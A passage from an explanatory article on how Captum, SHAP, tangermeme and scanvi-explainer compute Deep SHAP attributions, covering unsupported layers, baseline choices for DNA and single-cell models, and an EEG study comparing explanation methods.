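A programmer could write layer normalisation as a series of means, squares, inverse square roots and products, since Captum handles each of these. This would restore the correct total, though not the exact Shapley values. The same approach works for SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. Captum has no rule for PyTorch's built-in SiLU, but it has rules for the sigmoid and the product.

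Gated recurrent networks are harder to explain if they use PyTorch's built-in layers, because Captum can't reach the sigmoid and tanh functions inside. Captum's documentation suggests building such layers by hand. In *WIP*, a draft change to SHAP's TensorFlow code, a developer reported success with three kinds of recurrent layer, including the gated LSTM and GRU. At that stage the code worked only if each layer fed directly into the next, and the developer was still struggling with networks that join several inputs.

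SHAP's support for new layers has grown slowly. Its release notes from December 2023 to May 2026 list SELU (another one-input activation function), Identity and Flatten as additions to DeepExplainer, but nothing for attention or layer normalisation.

### How researchers use the packages

A background set sometimes has to depend on the input, as in work on DNA. Tangermeme creates baselines by shuffling each sequence in a way that preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, so the attributions reflect the arrangement of the letters rather than their overall composition. The older SHAP code accepts a function that creates new baselines for each input. The additivity check then has no fixed average output to use, so users have to switch it off. Captum also accepts a function, but calls it once per batch and compares every input in the batch with the same baselines. Users who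 want separate baselines for each sequence must therefore explain one sequence at a time.

tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* applies the method to Beluga, a network that predicts the binding of many proteins. After the tutorial's author inserted a motif called AP-1, the attributions for the protein JunD highlighted it and stayed low elsewhere. The tutorial insists on using exactly the same shuffled sequences when comparing attributions for different proteins. Otherwise, some of the difference could come from the baselines.

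scanvi-explainer's *scanvi_explainer.scanvi_deep.SCANVIDeep* extends DeepExplainer to SCANVI, a model used in single-cell biology. By default, it sets aside 80% of the data for the background and uses 128 cells from each group. Taking equal numbers prevents a common cell type from dominating the background, but it also changes the average output that each cell is compared with.

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, a study of depression, Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared Deep SHAP with integrated gradients, occlusion and two other methods. They used recordings of electrical activity in the brain from 70 patients and 70 healthy people. They trained a convolutional network on two-second segments, each with 400 measurements from 19 electrodes, and kept all segments from one person in the same part of the data.

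The gradient-based methods largely agreed with those that alter the input, while Deep SHAP's attributions differed more from the others. All the methods put some emphasis on similar regions, particularly in the right half of the brain. Šarčević and Frid call the study exploratory and warn that such explanations may not reflect how the network reached its prediction.

Deep SHAP's results differed from those of the other methods, but this doesn't show which method was closest to the Shapley values. Each segment has 7,600 measurements, far too many to compute those values exactly by trying every coalition. Šarčević and Frid also averaged the absolute values of the attributions over time, then over people. This shows which electrodes mattered most overall, but it discards the signs, so the averages no longer add up to a change in the network's output.
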